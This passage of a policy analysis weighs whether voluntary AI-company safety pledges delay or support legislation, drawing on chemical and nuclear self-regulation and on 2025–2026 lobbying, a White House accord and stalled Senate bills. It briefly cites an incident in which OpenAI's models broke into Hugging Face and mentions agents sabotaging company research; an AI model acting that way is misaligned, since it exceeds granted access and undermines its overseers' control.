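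The same two economists found that the scheme did prevent accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method gave only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI companies should be fairly good at stopping their agents from sabotaging the companies' research, and legislators should worry more about harms to people outside the company.

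Responsible Care is weaker evidence that voluntary schemes delay laws. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the trade association itself gave avoiding regulation as a reason for the scheme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a researcher, Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the scheme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. But Congress passed tough limits on toxic air pollution in 1990, only a year after the scheme began. Those limits might have been tougher still without Responsible Care, but studies of emissions can't show whether they would have been.

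King and Lenox could measure the scheme's failure only because a law forced both members and non-members to report their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is probably one of them, since researchers have no public database for comparing how often signatories' and non-signatories' models misbehave. The chemical industry later tightened the scheme by requiring every member to get independent certification, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates to 2005, sixteen years after the launch.

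### Nuclear power and the regulator in the background

Self-regulation has a much better reputation in the American nuclear industry. Part of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down in March 1979, and that December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes this as a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all the companies.

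By 2010 INPO had about 400 staff and an annual budget of roughly $100 million, funded by the companies. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president read the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's insurer charged less for sites with good grades, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. No AI evaluator has comparable resources or power over the companies it assesses.

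Even so, INPO could not make a resistant company act on its warnings. In a confidential letter in January 1988, its president, Zack Pate, described the history of one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), writing for the plant's owner, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had found clear evidence of decline in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade and told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". It sent more letters and inspectors, and Pate went to Philadelphia to complain in person. The NRC, which had also criticised the plant's management, received reports that operators were sleeping on shift and ordered a shutdown on March 31, 1987, 27 months after INPO's first warning.

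After the plant closed, INPO's criticism of the owner's recovery plan helped push out several top executives. INPO had that influence because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox think this threat may explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care failed. They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies, and that government regulation had reduced competition between them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a co-chair of the commission on the 2010 Gulf oil spill, which considered INPO as a model for oil drilling, also described INPO as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute.

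Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, and they share a reputation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, journalists and legislators questioned every developer. But AI companies compete fiercely, and no evaluator can call on a regulator with a clear power to shut down a dangerous system. The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the government can restrict a company's models, but an evaluator who doesn't know what would lead it to do so again can't credibly warn another company that it will be next.

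### Three signs to look for

The theory and the two industries suggest how to tell whether voluntary practice is replacing law or supporting it.

| Sign | If voluntary practice replaces law | If it supports law |
|---|---|---|
| What companies ask for | Relief from rules in return for voluntary steps | A binding version of what they already do |
| What officials say | The companies have this in hand | Some companies do this, so all of them should |
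| What happens to bills | A bill that was moving stops or shrinks after a voluntary step | Laws copy the practice |

Each sign can mislead, so a confident verdict requires all three to agree. A company can safely praise a bill that has no chance of passing. An official who decided against regulation years earlier may cite a voluntary scheme as an excuse. And most bills in Congress die whether or not anyone has signed a pledge.

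### What the companies have asked for

The best evidence for the substitution claim comes from OpenAI's requests to policymakers. In March 2025, in a submission to the White House on its planned AI strategy, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, with relief from state AI laws in return. That August, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI suggested to Governor Newsom that the state treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which are voluntary. OpenAI's concern about duplicate paperwork was reasonable, and the EU Code is backed by binding duties. But an agreement with a federal agency need not be, and California would have accepted it in place of its own rules.

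Google asked the White House in March 2025 to override state laws on frontier models. Meta refused that July to sign the EU Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

Anthropic twice took the other side. It opposed a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which made its own practice of publishing a safety framework compulsory for its large rivals. Self-interest could explain this too, since a company that already does what a rule requires gains when its competitors have to do the same. That doesn't make the law worse, but it makes a company's support a poor guide to whether a rule is strict enough. Support for a rule the company doesn't already meet is more revealing. Dario Amodei's call in 2026 for a federal agency that could block releases comes closer to that, because the agency could block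 Anthropic's own releases.

Demis Hassabis's plan for a voluntary phase followed by a compulsory one falls between the two positions. In the model's terms, the voluntary phase risks providing just enough safety that no one campaigns for the compulsory one.

The dispute over state laws matters more than most company statements about "regulation", because nearly all the American rules that bind developers are state rules. Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could be worth accepting if the federal law were strong. If it were weak, or if Congress simply banned state rules and left only promises in their place, voluntary practice would clearly be replacing regulation. Congress has so far refused to pass such a ban. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reports a vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban from a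 budget bill. Senator Cruz, the ban's main supporter, soon promised to revive it, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*.

An adviser who hears that a company "supports federal regulation" should therefore ask whether it would support a federal bill that left stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act offers a test, because its July version overrode some state laws and its November version doesn't. A company that liked the July version but dislikes the November one was mainly interested in overriding state laws.

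### The White House case and the critics' case

President Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it "really is a form of protection". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The case for voluntary action is stronger than these remarks suggest.

The accord applied from the day the companies signed it, while most of the measures in the SAFE AI draft wouldn't start for 18 months. Companies can change a voluntary test as soon as a model makes it obsolete. They know far more about their systems than any agency does, and they may share that knowledge more freely with officials who aren't collecting evidence for a penalty. A bad statute could slow American developers while foreign ones carried on, and Trump has vowed not to "stifle" the technology.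 Breaking the accord would also be risky for a company, because the administration had already shown in June that it could take a company's best models off the market. The accord also allows for legislation if the voluntary approach fails.

The point about June is the most persuasive, because it gives the accord the kind of backing that made INPO work. But the NRC had its own published rules and inspectors, and it could act on what INPO told it. Under the accord, the auditors report to each company's board, so the government might never learn that a company had broken its promise. The accord also has no deadlines, which weakens the argument about speed.

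Critics can argue from the same facts that the accord was how an administration that did not want a law responded to a public that was close to demanding one. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were five weeks away. Politicians could show worried voters a one-page document signed by nearly every leading developer, and it required very little of the companies. If the public's attention then moved on, the companies could reinterpret their promise, and Congress might not pass a law until the next disaster. The companies' influence also went beyond the accord. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president.

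The critics are right about the incentives, but it is harder to show that the accord changed the outcome, because the president already opposed regulation. Two weeks before the accord, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported his opposition and the lack of agreement in Congress. He would probably have vetoed a bill, so he didn't need a pledge from companies to stop one. The accord may still have had the smaller effect of making his position easier to defend.

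Some officials have instead treated voluntary restraint as a reason to legislate. When Anthropic held back a powerful model in the spring of 2026, Warner commented, "I'm not sure every AI company would have been this responsible." Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* contrasts his response with that of Trump and Cruz, who were content to let the companies police themselves. Senator Schiff likewise responded to Sam Altman's September pledge by calling for a law that would bind everyone.

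### What happened to Warner's bill

Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill without a recorded vote, a request that a single senator can block, and a Republican objected. Two of his other bills passed, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he would keep trying. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump and the executives, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

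The Senate's wider effort was in trouble well before anyone signed the accord, which weakens the case for substitution. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described a bill under negotiation among Senators Amy Klobuchar, John Thune and Cruz as the only one with a chance before 2027. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators couldn't agree on how far it should go. Some pressure to act remained on September 15, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on the two senators' own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But early on September 29, hours before Trump met the executives, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the main talks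 had stalled. The signing came too late to have caused this, though senators who knew the accord was coming may have seen less need to compromise.

Cruz's record also offers a simpler explanation for his objection. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) says Cruz may be the most influential senator on AI. A year before the accord, he had published a framework he called "light-touch", with a draft bill that would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). As chairman of the Commerce Committee and a negotiator of the rival bill, he also had ordinary reasons to stop a colleague from getting ahead of him.

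Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that the next day Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. This is even more useful evidence, because the accord deals with companies' internal controls and gave nobody a reason to think that deepfakes were under control. If he blocked that bill anyway, he would quite possibly have blocked Warner's without the accord too. However, this compares only two bills, and he may have had a separate reason for each.

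The order of events is misleading for another reason. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies volunteer because a law is becoming more likely. A scandal such as the Hugging Face incident leads legislators to write bills and companies to sign pledges, so bills and pledges will tend to appear in the same weeks even if neither affects the other. Because most bills fail anyway, the pledges will then seem to have caused the failures.

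Better evidence of cause would be a legislator who stopped backing a bill because of the accord, or a clause that negotiators deleted because companies had already promised the same thing. An adviser can look for both in committee records and successive drafts. The substitution claim would also look much stronger if bills on outside audits, which the accord covers, progressed more slowly over the next year than equally popular bills on topics it leaves out.

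### Laws that came after voluntary practice

State laws are the best evidence against the claim that voluntary practice replaces regulation. California made the companies' voluntary safety frameworks a legal requirement, New York followed, and Illinois also required outside audits, which no company had fully carried out. The frameworks may have affected demand for legislation, but they didn't prevent these three laws.

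Voluntary practice might still have weakened the laws. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to undergo yearly independent audits. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, had no audit requirement. He said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how risky their uses were. He did not argue that the companies were already doing enough. The law did end up weaker, but voluntary practice was at most a background cause.

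The EU's rules for frontier models took effect after companies had adopted safety frameworks, but voluntary practice can't have prompted the AI Act, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before any of those frameworks existed. Voluntary practice had more influence on the Code of Practice, which calls for much the same documents that leading companies were already publishing.

In the weeks after the accord, members of Congress made more ambitious proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act and the plan for SAFE AI. If the accord was meant to end the argument over regulation, it failed within two months. But a bill is much easier to introduce than to pass. The accord could also have delayed a federal law by a few months, and Congress almost never moves fast enough for a delay that short to be noticeable.
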